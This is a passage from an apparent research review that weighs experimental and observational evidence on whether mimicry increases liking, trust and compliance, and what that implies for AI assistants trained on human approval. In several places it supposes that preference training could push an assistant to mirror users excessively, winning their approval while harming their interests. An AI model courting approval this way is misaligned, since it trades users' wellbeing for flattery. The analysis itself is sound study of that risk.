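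A defender of mimicry can also argue that virtual reality leaves out too much. Copied posture may please people only when it comes with eye contact, well-timed turns and shared expressions, as it does in ordinary conversation. Hale and Hamilton accept that this could explain their result, but conclude that copied head and torso movements do not substantially increase rapport or trust by themselves. In *Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Reality*, Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues did find a benefit from a virtual character that nodded naturally. However, their character mixed copied nods with the small, fast nods of an attentive listener, so people may have liked being listened to rather than being copied.

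### Live partners again

Experiments with real people have not settled whether being copied increases liking. In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders*, Erwin, Liu and colleagues (2022), including Chartrand, repeated the photograph task in a modified form with 118 women, 31 of whom had a history of an eating disorder. The confederates did not know the hypothesis. When the confederate copied them, the women as a whole liked her less and found the conversation less smooth.

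The drop in liking is less certain than the reported p of 0.034 implies, because the accompanying test statistic, an F of 3.40 with 1 and 114 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p of about 0.07. The drop in smoothness (p = 0.012) depended on whether the participant had a history of an eating disorder. Among the women the confederate copied, those with such a history found the conversation less smooth than the others did. There was no such difference among the women she did not copy.

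The 87 women without such a history did not show the expected benefit either, and Erwin and colleagues call this a failure to replicate. Nobody rated how well the confederates copied, so the copying may have been too faint to please participants, but that would not easily explain why the ratings fell.

Erwin and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that women who reported more autistic traits tended to give lower liking ratings to a confederate who copied them. Each extra point on a 50-item questionnaire was associated with a drop of 0.07 on the seven-point liking scale. If reactions to mirroring vary this much between people, an average preference for it in rating data could hide a sizeable group who dislike it.

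*Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness* (Rauchbauer, Jank and colleagues, 2023) uses a different comparison. Three to five seconds after a participant changed posture, a confederate either copied the change or made a different movement. If the participant leaned forward, for instance, the confederate might cross her legs. The researchers call this second response anti-mimicry. The confederate is equally active and responsive in both conditions, so only the resemblance differs.

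The participants were 180 women who spent 20 minutes with the confederate. To measure closeness, the researchers showed each woman a stick figure approaching her own on a screen, and she stopped it where she felt comfortable. The women also rated how willing they were to help the confederate, and could give part of their €10 payment to Doctors Without Borders while nobody was watching. Scores on an empathy questionnaire predicted all three outcomes much better than copying did. For willingness to help, the Bayes factor was 61,690 after correction for multiple comparisons.

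That enormous number compares a model based on empathy with a model based only on copying. The empathy model would win easily if empathy mattered a lot and copying mattered a little, so the number does not show that copying had no effect. For these outcomes, the main analysis does not compare a model with copying against a model with nothing, which would answer the question. The paper's title therefore claims more than this analysis can show.

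If people like a partner simply for responding to them, they would also like anti-mimicry, and the mimicry and anti-mimicry conditions would produce similar results. Rauchbauer and colleagues raise this possibility, though an earlier experiment from their group found that the movements needed to match. For an assistant, the closest equivalent to anti-mimicry would be the calm reply "That sounds like a hard week."

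People can also show approval by helping. In the best-known study of this, van Baaren, Holland, Kawakami and van Knippenberg reported in 2004 that mimicry makes people behave more generously. Studies of this kind found that people who had been mimicked gave more help even to charities and to experimenters who had not mimicked them. Westfal, Mischkowski and colleagues, in *Mimicry and prosocial behavior*, set out to repeat the 2004 study directly. *Psychological Science* accepted their paper in principle, which means the journal committed to it based on the plan, before the results could influence the decision. The results do not appear to be out yet. Some newer support comes from outside the laboratory, including two field experiments with 460 people in Muniak, Genschow and colleagues' *The spillover effect of mimicry*.

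In 2022, Förster and colleagues repeated part of Chartrand and Bargh's 1999 work, testing whether people mimic a partner, as the first of the original experiments had. They found that people copied a partner's smiles but not foot shaking or face rubbing. This is a reason to doubt how much people copy each other's fidgeting, but it isn't evidence about whether people enjoy being copied.

### When copying puts people off

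Copying can lower ratings if it takes the wrong form. In the experiment by Casasanto and colleagues, 117 Dutch speakers talked for 10 to 15 minutes with a virtual man called VIRTUO, who asked about groceries, such as what ketchup tastes like. For one group, he repeated the participant's head movements after two seconds as a mirror would, moving towards the same side of the room. For a second group, he copied anatomically, so when the participant turned left, he turned to his own left, which is the opposite direction for two people sitting face to face. For the third group, he repeated the previous participant's movements.

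Participants rated VIRTUO on five qualities, such as friendliness and intelligence. His average rating was lower when he copied participants anatomically than when he did not copy them at all (p = 0.04), and much lower than when he mirrored them (p = 0.005). The two kinds of copying were equally prompt and predictable, so predictability cannot explain why people preferred mirroring. Casasanto and colleagues suggest that mirror-image movement is easier to process, or that it makes a partner look ready to cooperate.

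The data from Casasanto and colleagues are consistent with a modest ordinary benefit of mimicry but don't establish one. Mirror-image copying did better than no copying, but the difference could well be chance (p = 0.20). They also report a sign test, which uses only the direction of the differences, with p = 0.025. An approximate formula gives that figure when all five qualities favour mirror-image copying, but the exact calculation gives p = 0.06. The exact calculation also assumes that the five answers are independent, although they came from the same people.

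Too much copying may also be unpleasant. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* cites research in which inappropriate amounts of mimicry made people feel cold, and other work in which being copied made people feel threatened. A reward model that has learned only that some mirroring is good could easily push an assistant to mirror too much, particularly if raters rarely saw extreme examples.

People could also react badly if they notice the copying. The classic experiments provide little evidence on this because hardly anyone noticed. Of the 37 students copied in the photograph experiment, one remarked that the confederate had her legs crossed too, and she did not take it as mimicry. Copying by computers is easier to notice. In Hale and Hamilton's second experiment, 8 of 48 participants noticed copying with a three-second delay, compared with 1 of 26 at the same delay in the first. Participants in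 the second experiment may have had more chances to notice because they met two copying characters rather than one.

In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) found that people were more likely to notice a character's copying when it mirrored their head movements than when it copied them in other ways, so the form of copying that people seem to like best may be the easiest to detect. In another of their experiments, participants had to tell a human partner from a computer by movement alone. They did worse than chance when the computer copied them, apparently because the copying made it seem more human.

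Hale and Hamilton excluded participants who noticed the copying. This is reasonable in a study of unconscious effects, because people who notice may give whatever rating they think the researchers want. Research on synchrony, in which people move at the same moment rather than a few seconds apart, is more vulnerable to this problem because participants can hardly miss that they are moving together. But excluding participants who notice also means the results apply only to people who miss the copying, and a company training an assistant can't exclude such users. If copying raised liking by 0.2 standard deviations among those who missed it and lowered it by 1 among the one in six who noticed, the average effect would be zero.

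### Matching sadness and anger

None of these experiments bears directly on the gloom in "that week is trash". Chartrand and Bargh, Erwin and colleagues, and Rauchbauer and colleagues all told their confederates not to smile, and the virtual characters copied only head and torso movements. The researchers wanted to isolate posture and movement, which meant removing emotional mirroring.

Smiles would be the easiest expression to test but also the hardest to interpret, because someone who returns a smile is being friendly as well as copying, and people might like the friendliness alone. Sadness and anger would separate the two better, though an angry face can mean either that the listener shares the speaker's grievance or that the listener is angry with the speaker. The target of the anger is usually clearer in text, as in "ugh, your boss is the worst".

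Erwin and colleagues describe one experiment that did include sadness. Participants made a happy or a sad face on instruction and then watched a film of an actor making the same expression or a different one. When the actor's expression matched theirs, participants with autism showed less activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region associated with reward, than participants without autism. This suggests that being matched can be more rewarding for some people than for others. But the faces were posed and activity in a brain region does not measure liking, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an unhappy user would react to an assistant that sounds unhappy too.

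Some evidence also suggests that copying can convey understanding without sharing the other person's low mood. In a 1983 experiment that Chartrand and Bargh cite, clients thought counsellors more empathic when the counsellors copied their body positions. In another account they discuss, wincing at someone else's injury communicates roughly "I feel as you do". If that is right, people value being copied because it shows that the other person has understood, and an assistant could show this in plain words while staying calm. Experiments with language-model counsellors come closer to testing this than any study of posture can.

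### How large the effect could be

The published means and test statistics allow a rough comparison of the experiments on liking and rapport. A positive d means that people preferred the partner who copied them.

| Experiment | Rating | People | Approximate d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartrand and Bargh, Study 2 | Liking | 72 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Hale and Hamilton, Study 1 | Rapport | 50 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
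| Hale and Hamilton, Study 2 | Liking | 40 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| Casasanto and colleagues, mirror-image copying | Five qualities combined | 78 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| Erwin and colleagues | Liking | 118 | −0.4 | −0.8 to 0.0 |

Averaging the five results, with more weight on the more precise ones and an allowance for real differences between the experiments, gives about 0.2, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. That is too few results for much confidence, and they mix different ratings and designs. Bailenson and Yee's result would raise the average, as would *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, in which about 650 people rated someone 4.92 out of 7 with mimicry and 3.66 without it, a d of about 1. An effect that size is hard to reconcile with the others unless the procedures differed greatly. But journals have tended to publish positive results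 more readily than null ones, which would make the published average too high.

If d is 0.2, there is about a 56% chance that a randomly chosen person whose partner copied them gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person whose partner did not. In the earlier worked example, a similar win rate of 55% could more than double the share of mirrored replies. The interval of −0.1 to 0.5 corresponds to about 47% to 64%, and at 47% training would make mirroring rarer. These percentages describe how people rated a partner who did or did not copy their movements. A rater comparing two written replies side by side could have a much stronger preference, or none.

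## Laboratory and field experiments on copied words

A text assistant can't copy a user's posture, but it can repeat the user's words, so experiments in which one person repeats another's words are the closest human evidence on whether an assistant could win approval through mimicry. Many of these experiments measure compliance rather than liking, because researchers can count tips and donations without asking people how they feel.

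### Repeated orders and larger tips

In the best-known of these experiments, *Mimicry for money*, Van Baaren and colleagues (2003) had a waitress at an American-style restaurant in the south of the Netherlands repeat the order word for word to half of her customers. She gave the others a different positive reply, such as "Coming right up!", according to Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which summarises a *Nature* news report. When she repeated the order, the average tip almost doubled, to nearly 3 guilders (about $1.20 at the time).

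Customers might have tipped less when the waitress did not repeat their order, rather than more when she did. A second experiment therefore included a baseline, the average tip before the experiment began. Tips were larger with repetition than at baseline, which suggests that repetition increased them. But the customers may have been different in that earlier period, and the waitress may have behaved differently because she was not yet taking part in an experiment.

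Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan (2021), in *Does it pay to imitate?*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the waitresses behaved in the same way with everyone. The waitresses were told to, but the original paper reports no check that they did. They may, for instance, have said less to customers whose orders they did not repeat, and some customers may have found that impolite. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues make a similar criticism of a 2012 experiment by Müller, van Baaren and others, in which strangers were more likely to help someone who had copied both their movements and their language.

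Repeating an order also lets the customer check that the waitress got it right. Van Baaren tried to control for this in an article for the *Cornell Hotel and Restaurant Administration Quarterly*. When servers did not repeat the order, they still made it clear that they had taken it, in one case by writing it down at the table. Repeating the order verbatim still brought larger tips than writing it down or paraphrasing it aloud. Dutch restaurants add a service charge to the bill, so an extra tip is a fairly good sign that the customer was pleased, which makes tips closer to approval than most measures of compliance.

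However, the comparison doesn't fully rule out that customers found word-for-word repetition useful. A customer who sees the waitress writing can't tell whether she has the order right, and a paraphrase leaves a little room for error. Customers may have been paying for reassurance about their order, which an assistant would not provide by echoing "im cooked".

### Shops, hotels and charity collections

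Much of the later field work comes from Wojciech Kulesza, Dariusz Dolinski and their colleagues at SWPS University in Poland. *The Echo Effect* (Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues, 2014) found that customers of a currency exchange office were more willing to help when their words were repeated back to them. The order of the repeated words did not matter. Repetition also worked better than ordinary dialogue, although *The Conversational Chameleon* (Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues, 2016) found that both made people more likely to agree to a request.

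*The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* (Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues, 2023) reviews three more of the group's studies. Customers of a beauty shop spent an average of 101 zlotys when the saleswoman mimicked them and 41 when she did not. In a restaurant, mimicry doubled the average tip, and mimicking a customer even once made a tip more likely. Cable television customers rated the service more highly after five minutes with a technician who mimicked them.

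The 2023 paper adds two experiments. In the larger one, a hotel receptionist checked in 120 guests. If a guest said they had booked a double room for that day, she either repeated this back or gave only short replies such as "yes", "clear" and "done". Guests rated her 5.99 out of 7 when she repeated their words and 4.03 when she did not. They also rated the hotel higher when she repeated their words, at 4.50 compared with 3.08.

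The gap in the receptionist's ratings is about three times the standard deviation within each group. In Chartrand and Bargh's photograph experiment, the gap in liking was closer to half a standard deviation. Copying words is unlikely to have that much more effect than copying posture. The receptionist's curt replies are a more plausible reason for most of the difference, since guests who have just arrived at a hotel may well dislike being answered with "done".

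Muniak and colleagues, from the same group, ran the most informative of these field studies, the two experiments on charitable giving mentioned earlier. *Efekt ekstrapolacji*, Muniak's doctoral thesis (2024), describes them in detail. In the first, interviewers approached 216 people walking alone in a Warsaw park and talked to them for five minutes about online education during the pandemic. With some people, the interviewer copied their tone of voice and repeated what they had said. If someone said that online lessons were less effective than classroom lessons, the interviewer would say that they understood and repeat the statement as that person's opinion. With the others, the interviewer said only "yes" and "I understand". Then either the interviewer or a stranger with a charity's logo around their neck asked for a donation.

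In the second experiment, with 244 people in another park, a stranger always asked for the money. The experiment also added a group who had no conversation before the request. The reported average donations, with and without the people who gave nothing, imply the following shares of donors.

| Who asked for the donation | Donated after mimicry | Donated after "yes" and "I understand" | Donated with no conversation |
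|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, the interviewer | 51% | 31% | not tested |
| First experiment, a stranger | 47% | 25% | not tested |
| Second experiment, a stranger | 32% | 15% | 15% |

These differences are large but imprecisely estimated. In the second experiment, mimicry multiplied the odds of donating by 2.75 compared with the plain interview (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 6.13). Muniak and colleagues also conclude from Bayesian analyses that the effect is weaker than earlier research and theory assumed.

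They found that mimicry made people more likely to donate but did not make them donate more. Average donations did rise, however, when people who refused counted as zero, partly because fewer refused. Among those who gave something, the first experiment's averages were also higher after mimicry (12.09 zlotys against 7.90 when the interviewer asked, and 11.37 against 8.65 when a stranger did), but only 83 people in that experiment gave anything, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Comparing donors alone can also mislead, because mimicry may have persuaded some reluctant people who then gave very little.

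The no-conversation group only partly addresses the problem of unnatural controls. It shows that the plain interview did not put people off giving. But *The Conversational Chameleon* found that ordinary dialogue makes people more willing to agree to a request, so a normal five-minute chat should have raised donations above the no-conversation level. The plain interview did not, perhaps because "yes" and "I understand" hardly amount to a chat. Mimicry may therefore have raised donations more than a poor conversation would, rather than more than a normal one.

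The stranger's success also makes it harder to apply these results to assistants. If people gave because they had come to like the interviewer, they should have given less readily when a stranger asked, but who asked made no significant difference. Muniak suggests that mimicry improved people's mood. In the second experiment, people whom the interviewer had copied reported a better mood before the request, and mood statistically accounted for the link between mimicry and giving. This evidence is only suggestive because the experiment did not manipulate mood separately.

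If mirroring wins approval by improving people's mood, ratings from users could reward it more than side-by-side comparisons would. A contractor who compares two replies on one screen judges both in the same mood, so any improvement in mood from the mirrored reply would not favour it over the other. A user who gives a thumbs-up at the end of a pleasant conversation could credit the assistant for that mood.

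Of the ten articles mentioned so far that report benefits of mimicry for tips, sales, service or helping, van Baaren is an author of three and Kulesza is an author of the other seven. Repeated success by one group is better evidence than a single study, but the same group often reuses its procedures. If minimal replies such as "yes" and "I understand" are a poor comparison, every study that uses them will exaggerate the benefit of mimicry. Studies by independent groups that compare mimicry with more engaged replies would provide a better test.

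### Echoing words or showing understanding

Restating what someone has said in one's own words, usually called reflective paraphrase, can show understanding without copying much. To the user with the deadline, an assistant could write, "Your boss has brought the deadline forward again, and you don't know where to start." This keeps the content but drops the slang and most of the gloom.

The Polish experiments don't show whether people liked the copied words or liked being understood. The interviewers in the parks repeated people's whole opinions back to them, which copied their words but also showed that the interviewer had been listening. An interviewer who says "I understand" claims to have listened but doesn't prove it. The finding in *The Echo Effect* that word order didn't matter fits either explanation, since repeating the same words in a different order still shows that the interviewer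 listened.

Van Baaren's comparison of repeated and paraphrased orders is the most direct evidence, and it favours exact repetition. But restaurant customers want the waitress to get the details right, and repeating their words is a good way to confirm them. Someone complaining about work ("whole week is trash") may care more about whether the listener has understood the problem, so exact repetition is less obviously the best response.

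The two explanations have different consequences for preference training. If people value the words themselves, raters should prefer an assistant that echoes "cooked" to one that paraphrases calmly. But raters who value being understood should like a good paraphrase just as much, so training would not favour mimicry over it. Even then, a reward model could learn to reward mimicry if raters only ever compared echoing replies with replies that ignored what the user had said.

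### Copying in a text negotiation

Text chat has no tone of voice or facial expression, so it is closer to using an assistant than a conversation in a restaurant is. *Early words that work* (Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur, 2011) reports two experiments in which business students negotiated a job offer by online chat. One student played the recruiter and the other the candidate, and each earned points based on the terms they agreed. The researchers told some recruiters to copy the candidate's wording, abbreviations and emoticons, either only in the first ten minutes or only in the last ten.

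The first experiment had 66 students in Thailand, or just 11 pairs per condition. Recruiters who copied early earned an average of 6,182 points, compared with 4,345 for those who copied late and 4,691 for those given no instruction to copy. The difference between early and late copying was significant (p = 0.012), but the difference between early copying and no instruction fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

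It is also unclear how much the recruiters' early behaviour differed. In the first ten minutes, those told to copy early said they did so 35% of the time, while those told to copy late reported 28%. Swaab and colleagues could not check these estimates because most of the chat logs lacked timestamps.

In the second experiment, with 48 Dutch and American executives, coders who did not know the conditions counted how often recruiters repeated the candidate's words. Recruiters told to copy early did so about three times in the first ten minutes, compared with once for those told to copy late. The early copiers again earned more, 6,183 points against 4,758. This experiment had no group without copying, so it can't show whether early copying helped the recruiters or late copying hurt them.

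Swaab and colleagues attribute the benefit to trust, which they think forms early and then affects the rest of the negotiation. But candidates in the second experiment earned fewer points when the recruiter copied them early (4,867) than when the recruiter copied them late (6,542). The first experiment found no such disadvantage for candidates, and both samples were small, so the result may not replicate. If it does, mirroring can gain a person's trust while leaving them worse off, which is the danger with an assistant trained on approval.

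### A partner that reused or avoided people's words

Lelonkiewicz and colleagues ran two of the best-controlled tests of copied words, and preregistered both. They recruited native speakers of British English online and told them they would be working with another participant, but the partner was a computer program. The participant and the program took turns naming a picture and picking out the picture the other had named.

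Ten pictures had two names that were about equally common, such as "eraser" and "rubber". The participant named each of these pictures first, and the program named it a few turns later. With some participants the program always reused their word, and with the others it always chose the alternative, such as "rubber" after the participant had said "eraser".

The participants then played an investment game that measured cooperation. In each of six rounds, they had 40 credits and decided how many to put into a pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3, and the two players shared the result. Finally, participants rated the partner and the interaction from 1 to 9. The questions included Chartrand and Bargh's original two, on liking and smoothness.

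The second experiment followed the same plan but began with an exchange of introductions, to make the partner seem more like a person. The program's message mentioned dancing, Indian food and Berlin, and included a few typing errors to make it convincing. The researchers also gave participants a short questionnaire on autistic traits.

| Average score | Program reused the participant's word | Program used the other word |
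|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (155 people), partner | 5.60 | 5.57 |
| Experiment 1, interaction | 6.15 | 6.27 |
| Experiment 1, credits invested | 25.9 | 25.5 |
| Experiment 2 (147 people), partner | 6.10 | 6.03 |
| Experiment 2, interaction | 6.75 | 6.56 |
| Experiment 2, credits invested | 25.8 | 26.9 |

None of the six differences was significant, and they did not all point in the same direction. Autistic traits did not significantly change how people responded to copying, unlike in Erwin and colleagues' exploratory analysis of copied posture.

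The choice of control makes this null result more informative. People in conversation normally reuse some of each other's words, so a partner who never does so is unusual. If people enjoy being copied, or dislike a partner who avoids their words, each effect should have widened the gap between the program that always reused their words and the one that never did, yet there was hardly any gap.

If the experiments had found a difference, the control would have made it impossible to tell which program caused it. Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues (2023), in *Mimicry or Responsiveness?*, had a related problem with facial expressions. People did not like an actress who copied their expressions significantly more than one who responded with a different expression (p = 0.127), contrary to the paper's abstract.

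Unlike the waitress, the program could not be warmer or more talkative with the people it copied, because it gave a one-word answer in both conditions, after the same range of delays.

Still, the experiments can't rule out a small effect. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.50. Their calculation used a strict threshold (p < 0.017) because they had three outcomes. With that threshold and about 77 people in each group, the chance of detecting d = 0.2 is about 19%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, they would have needed roughly 880 people per experiment.

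For ratings of the partner, the averages and confidence intervals reported in the two experiments imply a combined d of about 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.3. That interval excludes an effect as large as the one in the photograph experiment, but it includes 0.2, roughly the average for the experiments on copied movement. Training could still amplify a preference that small.

Defenders of mimicry can object that repeating ten single words is a very weak form of copying. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people sitting alone at a computer may not have treated the task as a social interaction. In two earlier laboratory experiments with the same task, participants saw their partner beforehand, and copying had some benefits, though inconsistent ones. Copying improved ratings of the interaction but not cooperation in the first experiment, and cooperation but not ratings in the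 second.

The lack of social contact makes the online experiments less like a restaurant visit and more like using a chatbot, where the user also sits alone and reads words on a screen. But conversations with assistants can be long and personal, and the participants here never discussed anything that mattered to them. The result counts most strongly against the idea that people automatically like whoever repeats their words.

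Experiments on copied grammar are no more consistent. In these, a partner reuses the participant's sentence structure but not necessarily the words, for example by following "the boy gave the girl a book" with "the nurse gave the man a cup" rather than "the nurse gave a cup to the man". Lelonkiewicz and colleagues review four such results. In a 2018 study by Abrahams and colleagues, this copying did not make people more helpful. In a 2019 study from the same laboratory, only native speakers of the language spent longer helping a partner who had copied their grammar. Schoot and colleagues reported in 2016 that copied grammar made people like their partner less in one experiment and had no reliable effect in another.

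### Costs to the person copied

Mirroring could win a person's approval and still be bad for them. Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 204 people (*Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry*, 2026). An interviewer spoke to each of them online for ten minutes about close relationships and self-esteem. She copied their words for the first five minutes, the last five, the whole interview or not at all. The participants then completed a standard self-esteem questionnaire, scored from 1 to 4.

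Self-esteem averaged 2.77 after early copying, 2.31 after late copying, 2.48 after copying throughout and 2.60 after none. Only the difference between early and late copying remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The p-value for late copying versus none rose from 0.018 to 0.108 with the correction. An assistant that mirrors its user would probably do so throughout, and copying throughout did not differ significantly from no copying, so the experiment is only weak evidence that such mirroring would harm users' self-esteem.

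The copying in this experiment was also rather heavy-handed. If a participant habitually repeated a word or phrase, the interviewer ended each of her own sentences with it. Some participants may have felt mocked. An assistant that ended every sentence with a user's "ngl" could have a similar effect.

Another possible downside of mimicry concerns guilt. Muniak and Kulesza (2024), in *The Impact of Mimicry Behavior on Guilt*, expected mimicry to relieve it. In six small studies with 414 people in total, they first made students feel guilty. Some had to write about something they had done, while others were led to believe that their mistake had destroyed 19 completed surveys. An interviewer then talked to them about the education system, copying only some of them.

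Students whom the interviewer copied felt guiltier afterwards. The average effect across the six studies was d = 0.43. In the two studies that used only verbal mimicry, the effects were 0.65 (p = 0.037) and 0.39 (p = 0.053). Muniak and Kulesza call their conclusions preliminary, partly because combining several small studies of one's own can produce misleading results. They measured guilt only at the end, so copying may have made guilt fade more slowly rather than increased it. Either way, the studies don't support the idea that echoing an unhappy person makes them feel better.

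Hipsz and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Muniak and others in which people were more likely to deceive someone who had mimicked them. Muniak and Kulesza cite the same study as evidence that mimicry increases liking. If both accounts are right, people can like a mimic more and be less honest with them. Some of those lies may be meant kindly, in which case people might also rate a mimic higher than they think the mimic deserves.

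The evidence that mimicry can make people feel threatened is weaker than it once seemed. *Money and Mimicry* (Liu, Vohs and Smeesters, 2011) reported this effect in people who had been reminded of money, but library records now list the paper as retracted.

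## Mirroring in recorded conversations

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher told someone to copy a participant. Recorded conversations show how much people and assistants match each other when nobody has asked them to. They can also show whether people who match more closely like each other more, but not whether the matching causes the liking.

### Speed dates and couples

In the best-known study of this kind, Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues (2011) measured how similarly pairs used function words, which they called language style matching (LSM). Students at Northwestern University went on four-minute speed dates and reported within a day which partners they wanted to see again. The researchers transcribed 40 of the dates. Among pairs with LSM above the median, 33.3% both wanted further contact, compared with 9.1% of the other pairs.

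Those percentages imply that only eight pairs wanted to meet again, six out of 18 and two out of 22. If matching had nothing to do with interest, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 11% of the time. The main analysis, which used the exact scores, found stronger evidence of a link (p = 0.039). Each extra standard deviation of LSM multiplied the odds of mutual interest by 3.05, which would raise a 20% chance to about 43%. The researchers picked the 40 dates to cover a wide range of quality, which would have exaggerated the link if the sample included more very good and very bad dates than usual.

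Two people can score high without sounding as if they're copying each other. In an excerpt from a well-matched date, the man and the woman used negations at almost the same rate. She came from a town of 700 people and guessed that his, in New Jersey, had "probably not 700". He then said that, "believe it or not", it had a lot in common with Iowa, her home state. In an excerpt from a poorly matched date, the woman said "no" once and the man used no negations, which would give that class of words a score of zero. Scores for whole dates are steadier because each person spoke about 429 words, but they still measure overall similarity rather than echoing.

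In their second study, Ireland and colleagues collected ten days of instant messages from 86 young couples. Three months later, 76.7% of the couples with above-median matching were still together, compared with 53.5% of the rest. This result is based on many more events than the speed-dating result.

However, speed daters who matched more did not think they had more in common (r = 0.06), and couples who matched more were not significantly more satisfied with their relationship (r = 0.11, p = 0.32). A rater's approval of a chatbot's reply is closer to satisfaction than to staying together for three months.

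Larger samples support the weak link with satisfaction. Bierstetel, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between language style matching and relationship commitment and satisfaction*, combined data on 383 couples from five laboratories. They expected couples with more closely matched language to be more committed, which might have explained why such couples stay together. Their first study, of 82 people, supported this, but their second, of 158, and preregistered analyses of three more data sets did not.

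Across all 766 people, matching correlated at 0.05 with commitment (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15) and at 0.10 with satisfaction (−0.002 to 0.20). A correlation of 0.10 means that if we picked two people at random, the one from the better-matched couple would be more satisfied about 53% of the time. Bierstetel and colleagues did not test whether couples broke up, so the finding about stability could still be right. But commitment and satisfaction strongly predict stability, so it is harder to see how matching would help couples last.

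Ireland's doctoral dissertation, *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, found somewhat better support for a link with attraction. In four-minute face-to-face conversations, both men and women were more interested in contacting a partner when their language styles had converged. In eight-minute online chats, which are more like talking to a chatbot, only men showed this pattern.

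Research on accommodation in general is more favourable. Soliz and Giles (2014) reviewed 149 articles and combined the results of 76 of them, covering 18,382 people. *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon* summarises their conclusion that accommodation is reliably associated with better evaluations of the speaker, the conversation and the relationship. But accommodation is much broader than matching words. For example, the meta-analysis includes "reluctant accommodation", and counting pronouns can't measure reluctance. Where people report both how well a partner adjusted to them and how much they like that partner, their liking may also affect how they rate the adjustment.

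### Why matching and liking go together

Even a strong correlation would not show that matching causes liking. In earlier experiments, people copied those they wanted to get along with, so the liking may come first. Ireland and colleagues suspect that each increases the other.

Attention could also produce both matching and interest. Suppose half of all pairs on speed dates are paying close attention. Of these pairs, 80% match closely and 40% want to meet again. Of the inattentive pairs, only 20% match closely and 4% want to meet again. Suppose too that matching has no effect on interest, so nobody could win a second date by matching more closely. Among the closely matched pairs, 33% will still want to meet again (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 4%), compared with 11% of the others. That is nearly the gap in the speed-dating study.

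Shared topics have a similar effect. Two people talking about their childhoods will both say "I" and "my" a lot, and they may enjoy the conversation because they have found something to share. People with similar backgrounds may also talk alike before they meet. Ireland's dissertation adds that some people speak in a typical style, which resembles most other styles. These speakers get high scores with nearly everyone, and listeners may like them because they are easy to follow.

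Language Log's *Little words* (2011) criticised a news story that had turned the speed-dating correlation into advice on making people fall in love. It also suggested that LSM may reflect how evenly two people share a conversation. If one person tells a long story while the other says "really?" and "oh no", their function words will differ however well they get on.

In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) analysed 500 recorded telephone calls in which strangers discussed assigned topics such as child care. Each speaker's function words resembled those in the partner's previous turn less than those in a random turn from another call. Chen and colleagues think this may happen because the speakers take on different roles, such as narrator and listener. Many turns were only a few words long, which makes the measure less reliable, but the result shows that matching is not an automatic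 feature of conversation.

None of these explanations carries over neatly to assistants. Assistants don't converge with users out of attraction, as people on speed dates can. But shared topics and the roles of asker and answerer matter at least as much in chatbot logs as in conversations between people.

### ChatGPT and its users

Blevins applied the directional measure of convergence described earlier to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The sample included up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, and each conversation had two to ten exchanges.

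In English, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 on function words, meaning that its reply was about 7 percentage points more likely than usual to contain a given class of function word if the user's message did. Its users averaged 0.035. On common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT "overconverges", meaning that it matches its users more than people match each other. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to other people.

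One of the human comparisons was DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations for language learners. The averages without negations are calculated from the published scores.

| Type of word | ChatGPT | Its users | Speakers in DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| Articles | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Quantifiers, such as "much" and "few" | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
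| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 |
| Average of all nine classes of function word | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Average without negations | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| Common nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

Much of ChatGPT's lead on function words comes from negations. Without them, it is only slightly ahead of the speakers in DailyDialog, and it scores lower than they do on articles, prepositions and quantifiers. This comparison may understate overconvergence, because ChatGPT's long replies leave the scores for very common words little room to rise. In a second set of human conversations, technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, function-word scores averaged only about 0.02. The size of ChatGPT's lead therefore depends a lot on which people it is compared with.

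Message length could also create the appearance of convergence. Suppose half of a user's messages are short and half are long, and ChatGPT answers short messages briefly and long ones at length. Negations appear in 10% of short messages and replies and in 70% of long ones, and there is no other connection between the user's words and ChatGPT's. Overall, 40% of the replies contain a negation. Among replies to messages that contain a negation, 62.5% contain one too, because most of those messages are long. The convergence score is the difference, 0.225, which is slightly higher than ChatGPT's real score for negations.

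Blevins's analysis doesn't adjust for length, so we can't tell how much of the 0.213 comes from length. Matching length is also a kind of mirroring, and *Characterizing the spiral* notes that the earlier study of 16 language models by Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth found both matched length and matched function words. But a user who likes a short answer to a short question is not responding to copied words.

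### Nouns and the need to answer

The noun scores are the hardest to interpret, although they look like the clearest sign of mirroring. A useful answer about why a function returns an error has to repeat "function" and "error", and both are among the 100 nouns that Blevins counted in English. The study kept only nouns with at least one synonym in a dictionary database, so that each would in principle reflect a choice, but a programmer who asks about a "function" can't easily accept another word for it.

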